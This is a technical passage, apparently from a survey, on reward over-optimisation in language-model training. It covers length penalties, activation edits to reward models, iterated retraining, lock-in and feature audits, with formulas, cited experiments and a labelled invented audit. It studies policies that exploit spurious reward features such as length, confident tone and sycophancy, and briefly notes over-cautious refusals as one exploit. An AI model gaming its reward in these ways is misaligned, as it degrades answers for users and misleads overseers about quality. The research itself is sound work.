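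Removing a spurious feature from the learned reward can also lower the true reward, even if no other spurious feature replaces it. In the normal model, the true reward changes by $-\lambda w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_1,R)$. If longer answers tend to contain more correct facts, rewarding length also increases the number of correct facts, and removing that reward loses the gain. Lamparth and colleagues use "overcorrection" for a loss without a shift to other spurious features. They distinguish it from "bias substitution", in which another spurious feature shifts and the true reward fails to improve.

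### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for bias substitution in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against a frozen 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, using groups of four answers and $\beta=0.02$. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score and ran four random seeds at each setting.

They then asked the policies 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each policy gave an answer and the probability that it was right, and another language model checked the answer against the official one. They also gave the policies 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The table gives averages with 95% intervals:

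| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
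| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

The penalty caused the damage, since training without it left confidence and accuracy where they started. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" use up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already score them lower. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the lower scores for five reward models, including the one in this experiment. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than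 when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

This is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that measuring length wouldn't reveal, but weaker evidence that optimisation moved from length to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, but most of that came from a 0.15 fall in accuracy, and confidence rose by only 0.04. The experiment also didn't measure how much confidence contributed to the learned reward, so we can't calculate confidence's share of the gain or the effective number of features.

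Another possibility is that pressure to be brief damages free-form answers directly. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy fell just as far, the reward model's preference for confidence would not be needed to explain the drop.

The size of the penalty matters too. Unpenalised training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because training capped them at 256. The 4-point penalty roughly cancelled that growth, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were within the margin of error, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to having only four seeds. The clear harm appeared at 8 points, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than the original model's. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a reward that favours shorter answers, which goes further than removing a preference for longer ones.

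Sycophancy is a further test of the theory. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the author to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the author were 124.5 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post, so a length penalty should make endorsement more common. But in the GRPO runs, the rate at which policies abandoned correct answers showed no clear trend. Abandoning a correct answer when a user doubts it is different from siding with the author of a post, and the original model already did so 65% of the time, so the result isn't strong evidence against the theory.

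Other experiments suggest that the side effect depends on the setup. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty in PPO training of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining exploitation consisted of over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

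### Removing a direction from the reward model

A fixed penalty requires the developer to guess how much the reward model pays for length. Fein and colleagues estimate the preference from the reward model's own activations. They take pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute, such as a verbose and a concise correct answer to the same question, and record the final activation vector $h$ for each. The difference between the two groups' averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$. They then remove that direction from every answer's activations before the last layer computes the score:

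$$h' = h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

If the last layer is linear with weights $v$, this subtracts $(v^\top p)(p^\top h)$ from the score, so it is the same kind of edit as before, with $p^\top h$ as the feature and $v^\top p$ as the weight the reward model actually gives it. To remove several biases at once, Fein and colleagues make the directions perpendicular and subtract each in turn.

One test of the method used grade-school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A reward model that ignores verbosity should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, preferred the correct answer far more often when it was verbose. Several newer models did the opposite, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had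 curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in both kinds of model without reducing accuracy on concise answers, whereas a fixed penalty would have made the newer models worse.

Removing a direction for uncertainty also made reward models score the hedged version of an answer higher, but only where they had ranked the plain answers wrongly. Where they had ranked them correctly, they still scored the direct version of the correct answer higher. A uniform bonus for hedging would not produce this pattern.

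The method worked for length, uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list, but sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models resisted it. Fein and colleagues suggest that these biases are entangled with other features, so no single direction captures them. Their tests of length and uncertainty compare fixed answers, so they can show that a reward model has lost a bias but not how a policy optimised against the edited reward will behave.

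### Length corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues examined this by re-testing the activation edit and a second correction under best-of-$n$. The second correction, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it. For each prompt, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers, and each of five reward models chose one with and without the corrections.

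On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the curve correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when measured across all prompts together. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-$n$, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

Suppose essay prompts get answers of about 400 words that score around 4, factual prompts get answers of about 100 words that score around 1, and length makes no difference within either type. A curve fitted to score against length attributes the 3-point difference to the extra 300 words. Subtracting that curve lowers an answer's score by about 1 point, relative to another answer to the same prompt, for every 100 extra words. The correction removes a harmless difference between prompts but creates a preference for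 short answers.

The table gives the correlation within prompts on AlpacaEval and the win rate of the newly chosen answers over those chosen by the uncorrected reward model, adjusted for length:

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Curve correction | Activation edit | Win rate, curve | Win rate, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
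| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The activation edit reduced the correlation in every model and improved the chosen answers in four of the five. Its direction came from comparing long and short answers to the same prompt, which gave it an advantage because best-of-$n$ makes the same comparison. On the mathematics problems, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model.

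The edit removed most of the AllenAI model's small preference for short answers, but the answers the model chose got worse. The removed direction may have carried useful information, as in the overcorrection formula, or another spurious feature may have gained influence. The re-test can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't measure other features.

The ranking of the two methods is tentative, because the re-test shares three authors with the activation edit and used the curve correction at its default strength. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, training policies on corrected rewards raised length-adjusted win rate by about 7 to 9.5 points. Under best-of-64, the curve correction had small effects in both directions. The re-test is more convincing about the measurement than about the ranking, because a correction that passes a test across prompts can fail within them.

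Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. Five, including the two re-tested methods, showed a fall in true reward in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better answers from the optimised policy but didn't measure enough other spurious features to rule out substitution, and tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule it out either. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the effect of the correction on the policy's true reward. The survey shows that researchers rarely check for substitution, but it doesn't show that substitution is common.

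### Retraining supplies the missing residual

Retraining can correct the weight on a feature without anyone naming the feature, because the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong change its weights the most. In the earlier example of gradient starvation, training stopped making much progress when the weights were about 0.94 on length and 0.24 on facts.

A policy optimised against this reward pads its answers. Suppose raters compare two of these answers and prefer the one with 1 more unit of facts, even though it is 3 units shorter. The old reward model gives that choice a probability of only 7%, so training on the comparison pushes the weights about 52 times as hard as one of the original pairs, towards less weight on length and more on facts. A frozen reward model has no such residual to correct it because it isn't trained on new comparisons.

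However, each comparison changes the reward model's weight on length in proportion to the difference in length between the two answers. If the policy has settled on one length, new comparisons don't change that weight, so it can remain after retraining.

Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of retraining, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters. Each round produced new comparisons on 1,000 instructions and a new 70-million-parameter reward model. PPO then optimised the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty ($\beta=0.0001$). Most settings had eight random seeds.

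The gap between the learned reward and the gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Fourth-round policies restarted from the original model still had a positive score at that KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds, and gains flattened after three rounds for most methods.

Some over-optimisation remained in every setting. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards, which can differ even when their averages agree. In all four rounds the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, so each new reward model was reliable only within a certain distance of the answers it was trained on.

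Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200. This could be because pooled data contain answers from several policies, so features vary more, or because there are four times as many comparisons by the fourth round. Sampling from all rounds while keeping the total number of comparisons constant did slightly better than using only the latest data and clearly worse than pooling everything, so most of the advantage probably came from the amount of data.

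Combining the reward models was less effective than pooling the data. Averaging the scores or weights of all the reward models trained so far did about as well as using only the newest one. But with reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling the data by the fourth round.

### Lock-in

A policy can keep what it learned from an earlier reward model even after training against a better one. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting each round from the original model with continuing from the latest policy. Both approaches used comparisons sampled from all rounds. The restarted policies improved every round. The continued ones over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

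The KL penalty can cause this kind of lock-in if it measures distance from the policy at the start of the round. With rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the first two rounds, the optimal second policy is then

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r_2(x,y)}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda\,(r_1(x,y)+r_2(x,y))}$$

The two rewards add up. If $r_1$ rewarded length and $r_2$ doesn't depend on length, the policy keeps giving long answers. To reverse this completely, $r_2$ would have to penalise length as strongly as $r_1$ rewarded it. If training restarts instead, only $r_2$ affects the policy.

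Loss of variety is a second cause. Suppose 10% of the original policy's answers end with a summary, and the first reward adds 10 to the log-odds of a summary. Summaries then appear in 99.96% of answers. If the second reward subtracts 5, a policy restarted from the original ends with summaries in 0.07% of answers, while one continued from the first round ends with them in 94%. Ordinary gradient training would have difficulty lowering the rate even to 94%, because the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is now about 220 times smaller than at the start, and 97% of batches of 64 answers contain no summary-free answer to reinforce.

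Wolf and colleagues blame the second cause, because prolonged optimisation had reduced the continued policies' entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are. The first cause probably mattered little, since their KL penalty was so weak. They measured the gold score and not individual features, so the experiment shows that the policies failed to recover but not which learned behaviours persisted.

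A compromise is to start each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. In tests, this improved the average score from round to round, more so with the larger reward models, but the most heavily over-optimised runs still didn't recover. Restarting is safer but discards whatever the policy learned correctly.

### Frozen and online rewards

Developers can refit the reward while the policy trains instead of waiting for the end of a round. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) does this with a reward learned from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. It describes each answer by eight features: its length, scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, and five topic proportions. A logistic classifier $D$ uses these features, their squares and their products to estimate the probability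 that an answer is a demonstration rather than the policy's output. The reward is $\log D$, so it is high for answers that resemble demonstrations.

The classifier is refitted on recent answers as the policy changes. A frozen version, which keeps the initial classifier throughout, was designed to test whether refitting stops the policy from exploiting length.

A calculation with length alone shows what refitting should change. Suppose demonstrations average 300 words, the policy's answers average 200, and both have a standard deviation of 50. For normal distributions, the classifier's log-odds rise with length at a rate of

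$$\frac{\mu_{\text{expert}}-\mu_{\text{policy}}}{\sigma^2}=\frac{300-200}{2500}=0.04\text{ per word}$$

The frozen version keeps this slope, so a 400-word answer still scores higher than a 300-word one, although the extra reward is small because $\log D$ flattens. With refitting, the slope reaches zero when the policy averages 300 words. If the average rises to 350, the slope becomes −0.02 and the reward favours shorter answers. The length reward therefore shrinks as the average approaches 300 words, just as a feature's correlation with the residual shrinks in stagewise regression as the model fits that feature.

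Wiliński and colleagues also compared the online reward with a fixed one that averages the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. A 3-billion-parameter model that had first learned to imitate the demonstrations won 79.0% of decided comparisons against the original model. Further training on the online reward raised this to 85.8%, while training on the fixed reward lowered it to 73.8%. When training started from the original model instead, the two rewards did about equally well, at 72.1% and 72.4%. The online reward can stop rewarding higher helpfulness scores once the policy matches the demonstrations, which may explain the difference after imitation. But the fixed reward also uses fewer features and doesn't use the demonstrations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refitting, as the comparison with the frozen version does.

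Refitting can correct only differences that the classifier can detect. If the policy adopts a fawning tone that doesn't change any of the eight features, the reward will stay the same.

### Whether repeated repair converges

Some hold that each repair removes an error and brings the reward closer to the true one, while others hold that it leads the policy to exploit the next flaw. The experiments don't contradict each other, because they test different repairs. Lamparth and colleagues edited one feature of a frozen reward, so nothing could correct a side effect of the edit. Wolf and colleagues let new comparisons change the whole reward, and the total error shrank.

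Their gap could narrow even if a policy shifted from one feature to another. A policy could exploit length in the first round, lists in the second and tone in the third, each less severely than the last, and the average scores would show only steady improvement.

The simulation also makes convergence easier, because the same gold model labels the comparisons and is used to judge the result. Human raters have biases. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors in assertive answers. New comparisons from such raters would not correct a reward model that favours a confident tone, because it would already predict their choices correctly. Retraining can therefore converge on what raters choose and still leave the policy overconfident.

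The newer reward models that penalise verbosity suggest a third outcome, in which retraining overcorrects for the same feature. Raters can recognise this error, so more comparisons of long correct answers with short wrong ones could reverse it. Telling convergence, movement and overcorrection apart would require measuring the same features, and checking quality independently, after every round of retraining.

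## Measuring concentration when the features are known

Measuring concentration requires knowing how much the reward model rewards each feature and how far the policy has shifted that feature. An analyst who already knows which features to watch can measure both during an ordinary training run.

### The procedure

1. Before training starts, list the features and fix how to measure each one.
2. Choose a fixed set of prompts. At every checkpoint, sample several answers to each prompt and record their features and learned reward.
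3. Fit the learned reward on the features, comparing only answers to the same prompt.
4. Multiply each feature's coefficient by its drift to get its contribution.
5. Report the shares, the effective number of features and the unexplained gain, next to a separate measure of quality.

Analysts should list the features before seeing which ones moved, because the effective number of features depends on the list. An analyst who picks them afterwards will tend to find concentration. Early checkpoints should also be close together so that they don't miss the early changes, as happened in Du and colleagues' mathematics run.

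The quality measure in the last step has to be independent of the learned reward. Lamparth and colleagues warn that a judge built to the same specification as the reward will repeat the reward's mistakes.

The third step estimates linear reliance. Let $\bar r$ be an answer's learned reward minus the average for its prompt, and let $\bar\phi$ be the vector of its features after the same subtraction. The coefficients are

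$$w=\big(\mathbb{E}[\bar\phi\,\bar\phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\bar\phi\,\bar r]$$

The second factor contains each feature's covariance with the score, and multiplying by the inverse matrix removes the part due to the feature's correlation with the others. In the earlier example, detail and headings have covariances of 1 and 0.6 with the score, but the formula gives the correct coefficients, 1 and 0.

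Lamparth and colleagues suggest also fitting the coefficients without subtracting the prompt averages. If a feature's coefficient is large in that fit but small in the centred fit, the feature mostly distinguishes between prompts, which gives the optimiser nothing to exploit.

### An invented audit

The numbers below are made up. Each coefficient is the change in learned reward per standard deviation of the feature among the reference policy's answers, and the drifts use the same units.

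| Feature | Coefficient | Drift | Contribution | Share of explained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 75% |
| Bullet points | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 9% |
| Confident tone | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 13% |
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 3% |

The contributions add up to 1.60 points, and the effective number of features, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, is 1.70. The coefficients alone don't show this concentration, because correctness adds nearly as much reward per standard deviation as length does, but the policy hardly improved correctness.

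If the learned reward rose by 2.0 points, 0.4 points (a fifth of the gain) are unexplained, so the effective number for the whole gain is uncertain. It would be 1.5 if the missing points also came from length, through some effect that the linear fit missed, and 2.7 if they came from a great many features that each added a tiny amount. As long as no hidden contribution is negative, the effective number lies between those two figures.

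Measuring only the final checkpoint can also miss a change in concentration during training. Suppose that halfway through training the drifts were 0.6 for length, 0.4 for bullet points, 0.4 for tone and 0.1 for correctness. Their contributions were then 0.36, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.05, for an effective number of 2.8. In the second half, length added 0.84 points, bullet points 0.03, tone 0.04 and correctness nothing, so the effective number for that half was 1.2. A developer who saw expert ratings rise until the midpoint and then stall would have good reason to stop training there.

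### Coefficients from the optimised policy's answers

The coefficients in the audit came from the reference policy's answers. If the learned reward were exactly a weighted sum of the listed features, the fit would recover the same weights from any set of answers in which the features vary separately. Real reward models are not linear, so the fitted weights depend on which answers the analyst uses.

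Suppose the reward for length flattens out, so a fit on the optimised policy's much longer answers gives length a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 0.6 and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

| Length coefficient | Length's contribution | Length's share of explained gain | Effective number | Unexplained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, from the reference policy's answers | 1.20 | 75% | 1.70 | 0.40 |
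| 0.2, from the optimised policy's answers | 0.40 | 50% | 2.84 | 1.20 |
| 0.4, the average of the two | 0.80 | 67% | 2.04 | 0.80 |

If the reward is a quadratic function of length and the spread of lengths hasn't changed, the average gives the exact contribution. In that case, the original audit credited length with 0.4 points too many, which hid half of the 0.8 points that the listed features failed to explain. A small unexplained gain therefore doesn't prove a good fit, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

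Fitting on the optimised policy's answers makes the coefficient hard to estimate if those answers are nearly uniform in length. When the spread in length falls to a quarter of its former size, the same precision takes 16 times as many answers. It is safest to report both fits.

Lamparth and colleagues show that the choice of answers in the audit set can reverse a coefficient's sign. Their example uses the learned reward $\phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3+\phi_1^2$, where only $\phi_3$ has real value. When the average of $\phi_1$ in the audit set matches the reference policy's, the reward's linear reliance on $\phi_1$ is 1.00. When the average is 1.5 standard deviations lower, the reliance is −1.40, because the squared term slopes downward there.

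A developer who subtracts the measured reliance on $\phi_1$ therefore makes opposite repairs in the two cases, even though the reward model and reference policy are the same in both. With the other settings, which include $\beta=4$, the first repair lowers the true reward by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.14.

### Two theorems about audits

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general limit on what an audit set can establish. Their first theorem shows that no score that depends only on the audit distribution, including ranking accuracy, win rates and linear reliance, can distinguish a successful repair from one that displaces the bias or lowers the true reward. This holds even if the analyst knows the true reward of every answer in the audit set.

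The proof is an example with three features. The true reward is $\phi_3$, the learned reward is $\phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3$, and the repair removes $\phi_1$. In the audit set, all three features are independent. The developer then uses the repaired reward with one of four reference policies, which differ only in how $\phi_1$ correlates with the other two features. From the rule that features drift by $\lambda\Sigma w$, the repair has these effects at $\lambda=1$:

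| Correlation of $\phi_1$ with $\phi_2$ | Correlation of $\phi_1$ with $\phi_3$ | Change in $\phi_2$ | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, with a shift in another spurious feature |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, the reward model and the repair are identical in all four rows, so every audit score is too.

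The third row is an odd example of a displaced bias because the policy's use of $\phi_2$ goes down. Lamparth and colleagues count a shift in either direction in another spurious feature as displaced bias, but their theorem doesn't depend on this choice. If the correlation between $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ is −0.5 instead, $\phi_2$ rises by 0.5 and the audit scores still don't change.

For the same reason, the audit set does not reveal concentration. With the unrepaired reward and uncorrelated features of unit variance, each feature supplies a third of the gain, and the effective number is 3. If $\phi_1$ instead has a variance of 10 under the reference policy, it supplies 10/12 of the gain, and the effective number is 1.4. An audit set drawn from a different distribution gives the same coefficients in both cases.

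The theorem applies only when the audit set differs from the reference policy's own answers, as it usually does in reward model benchmarks. When the audit set consists of those answers and $\beta$ is known, an analyst can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the optimised policy's behaviour without training it. This works only for light optimisation. If scores are normally distributed, 10,000 reference answers carry as much information as about 1,350 samples drawn directly from the optimised policy at a KL divergence of 1, and less than one sample at a divergence of 5.

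Audit scores can still be useful predictors despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-$n$ and 0.61 under PPO. A developer can reasonably use such a benchmark to discard bad reward models, but not to certify that a repair has worked.

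The second theorem states that the analyst can determine which outcome occurred by also sampling answers from the policies optimised before and after the repair, and measuring the change in true reward and in every other spurious feature on the list. The proof is nearly immediate because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these same changes. The theorem is useful mainly as a specification of what to measure, and both requirements are hard to meet. Developers rarely have the true reward, and finding no displacement onto the listed features does not rule out displacement onto others.

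In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-$n$ or a short training run with at least two reference policies from different model families. If the true reward falls, they suggest repeating the repair at partial strength. If a lower strength helps, the full repair went too far. If none does, the repair probably removed something useful.

Measured changes are never exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change only when it exceeds its sampling error at a stated significance level. With 1,000 independent answers from each policy, the 95% margin on a drift is about 0.09 standard deviations, so the invented audit's drift of 0.1 in correctness barely qualifies. Testing many features also produces false alarms. With 20 independent features and no real changes, at least one feature will cross its 95% margin 64% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they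 would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a displaced bias.

### Correlated features and misleading averages

When two features nearly always occur together, the data provide little evidence about which one raises the reward, and a fit can shift the coefficient from one to the other with almost no loss of accuracy. This shift changes the explained gain if the policy moved the two features by different amounts. In the invented audit, length drifted by 2.0 and bullet points by 0.5, so moving 0.1 of coefficient from bullet points to length adds 0.15 points to the explained gain.

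The usual warning sign is the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a feature's variance that the other features predict. Many analysts drop a feature when its factor exceeds 5. Suppose length and bullet points have a correlation of 0.9 and neither is correlated with tone or correctness, so each has a factor of 5.3. If the analyst drops bullet points, the coefficient on length includes their effect and rises from 0.6 to $0.6+0.9\times0.3=0.87$. Length's contribution becomes 1.74 points, the explained gain becomes 1.99 of the 2.0 points, and the effective number falls to 1.29. The audit now appears to explain almost all of the gain, but it is less accurate because it attributes the effect of bullet points to length.

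Lamparth and colleagues suggest ridge regression for nearly redundant features. Its penalty pulls the coefficients of correlated features together, so it errs in the other direction. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the coefficients are 0.50 for length and 0.35 for bullet points, and the effective number is 1.89. More data, or answers written to vary length and bullet points separately, would reduce the uncertainty without either distortion.

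Averages can also hide change. Suppose a reward model adds 0.6 points per standard deviation of length on essay prompts and subtracts the same amount on factual ones. A policy that lengthens its essays by two standard deviations and shortens its factual answers by two gains 1.2 points on every prompt. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, length has an average drift of zero and an overall coefficient of zero, so the audit attributes none of the gain to length. Computing contributions separately for each kind of prompt would show the full 1.2-point gain from length.

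A change in a feature's spread can also raise the score without changing the feature's average. If the score includes 0.1 times the square of a feature with mean zero, doubling that feature's standard deviation from 1 to 2 adds 0.3 points to the average score. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that average drift misses such changes, but argue that length, confidence and sycophancy mostly show up in averages. Recording each feature's standard deviation at every checkpoint would test this with little extra computation.

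### Edits that change one feature

A regression coefficient shows that a feature is associated with a higher score, but the feature may not cause it. For example, longer answers may score well because they contain more facts, and the number of facts may not be on the list of measured features. A controlled edit can test whether a feature affects the score by changing only that feature of an answer and scoring both versions.

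The difference can be large. Suppose that in the invented audit a standard deviation of length is 100 words, and adding 100 words of pure padding raises the score by 0.25 points instead of 0.6. A drift of 2.0 standard deviations would then add 0.5 points through padding. The other 0.7 of length's 1.2 points came from whatever usually accompanies longer answers, if the policy supplied that too. If it didn't, the audit's figure for length includes 0.7 points that the policy never received.

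Fein and colleagues used edits for length and hedging to reveal biases in five reward models, and they designed another edit for stated confidence. They append a rating of low, medium or high confidence to a correct answer and record which version scores highest. They then compare the preferred rating on questions the reward model gets right and questions it gets wrong. A well-calibrated reward model prefers high confidence only on questions it gets right, so preferring it on every question is a bias.

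An edit meant to change one feature usually changes others too. The hedge that Fein and colleagues add expresses uncertainty, but it also makes the answer about seven words longer. They produced verbose answers by asking a language model to expand a correct solution, which may have changed the explanations as well as the length. Reward models also respond to the style of particular language models, so a rewrite can change the score because a different model wrote it. A sensible control is to have the model that made the edit also rewrite the answer without changing the feature, and to subtract the effect of that rewrite.

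Editing answers can also reveal unexpected rewards. Lamparth and colleagues summarise an audit by Wang and colleagues (2026) of the Skywork reward model used in their own length-penalty experiment. Wang and colleagues rewrote answers without changing their length, then compared the reward model's scores with a strong language model's judgements. Of 17 candidate attributes, 10 raised the reward model's score but made the answer worse in the language model's judgement, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A policy may never learn to use triple spaces, so these results give possible coefficients but no drifts.

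### The feature imprint of a reward model

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied the regression step to a public Anthropic preference dataset of 160,800 answer pairs. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer for 19 yes-or-no features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were values the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features that a reward model might learn by accident.

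They then regressed the scores of a 435-million-parameter reward model on these labels, with a separate constant for each prompt, and dropped features with a variance inflation factor above 5. They call the coefficients feature imprints. Training the model on the dataset raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The model's scores cover similar ranges before and after training, so the coefficients are roughly comparable.

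This is encouraging because training moved weight from a stylistic feature to an intended one. The reward model still ranked the answer people rejected above the one they chose in 26% of pairs. Some of those human choices may have been noise, since GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the human choice in only 34% of the pairs that the model ranked wrongly both before and after training.

Revel and colleagues also tried controlled edits, using a small language model to change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. Agreement with human choices dropped from 74% to 71%. With about 1,600 pairs, the standard error is roughly one point, so the drop is probably real but small. Of the features they tested, only changes in positive sentiment had a statistically significant link to new errors, raising the odds of an error by 12% to 13%.

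An imprint is a coefficient, so measuring concentration requires multiplying each feature's imprint by its drift. Suppose a policy's answers go from 90% to 95% harmless and from 30% to 90% eloquent. Harmlessness then adds $2.09\times0.05=0.10$ points to the reward, and eloquence adds $0.81\times0.60=0.49$. Eloquence contributes more than four times as much to the gain, despite its much smaller imprint.

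The labels are a weak point. Revel and colleagues report that some changed when a different language model assigned them. They also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs, so the imprints of those two features depend on the remaining 27%.

Unstable labels distort a measure of concentration by shrinking the measured contribution of features that are hard to label. Suppose a feature is present in half of all answers and the labeller gets 10% of them wrong at random. In a regression on that feature alone, the errors shrink the coefficient to 80% of its true value. They shrink the measured drift by the same factor, so the measured contribution is only 64% of the real one. A program can count words without error, but correctness and helpfulness are hard to label, so an audit will tend to overstate length's share and understate the shares of the features developers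 care about most.

### What counts as concentrated

An effective number of 1.70 means little without knowing what harmless training would produce. The number can be low by chance. In the normal model with uncorrelated features of equal variance, each share is proportional to the squared coefficient. If the coefficients are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the sum of squared shares for $K$ features averages exactly

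$$\frac{3}{K+2}$$

For four features this is 0.5, an effective number of 2. The invented audit's 1.70 is only slightly lower, so a reward model with arbitrary preferences could easily produce it. For 30 features the effective number is 10.7, so 1.70 would be strikingly low.

Squaring the audit's coefficients (0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5) gives a more specific comparison. The predicted shares are 42% for length, 10% for bullet points, 19% for tone and 29% for correctness, so the effective number is 3.3, about twice the measured value. If the features are uncorrelated, the concentration came mostly from some features being easier for the policy to change, since the reward model's coefficients were fairly even. Adjusting the reward for length would solve only part of the problem, because correctness would still be hard to improve.

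Neither calculation replaces a measured baseline, which developers could get by training the same language model on a reward they trust, with the same feature list and several random seeds. The mathematics runs by Du and colleagues come close to this, because a program checked the answers. Their effective numbers were between 1.04 and 1.70 and could not have exceeded 2, because they came from only two features. The runs still show that highly concentrated training can improve the answers.

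## Finding features that nobody has listed

An audit measures only the features on its list, so the contribution of an unlisted habit is left unexplained or attributed to a correlated feature. Several recent tools instead look for candidate features inside the networks. They often return a short list, but that is not direct evidence of concentration, because a tool designed to give sparse explanations will return a short list whether or not the gain is concentrated.

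### From activations to a list of features

A reward model turns an answer into a vector of activations $h$, usually a few thousand numbers, and its last layer converts that vector into a score, $r = v^\top h + b$. The individual numbers in $h$ rarely match anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Du and colleagues used to track a policy during training, rewrites $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

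$$h \approx \hat h = b_0 + \sum_i f_i u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active in this answer. In the common TopK version, the network computes a strength for every feature, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the directions so that $\hat h$ is as close as possible to $h$ over many texts. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so an analyst works out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most, or by asking another language model to summarise them.

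Because the last layer is linear, the score splits in the same way:

$$r = c + \sum_i w_i f_i + v^\top(h-\hat h), \qquad w_i = v^\top u_i$$

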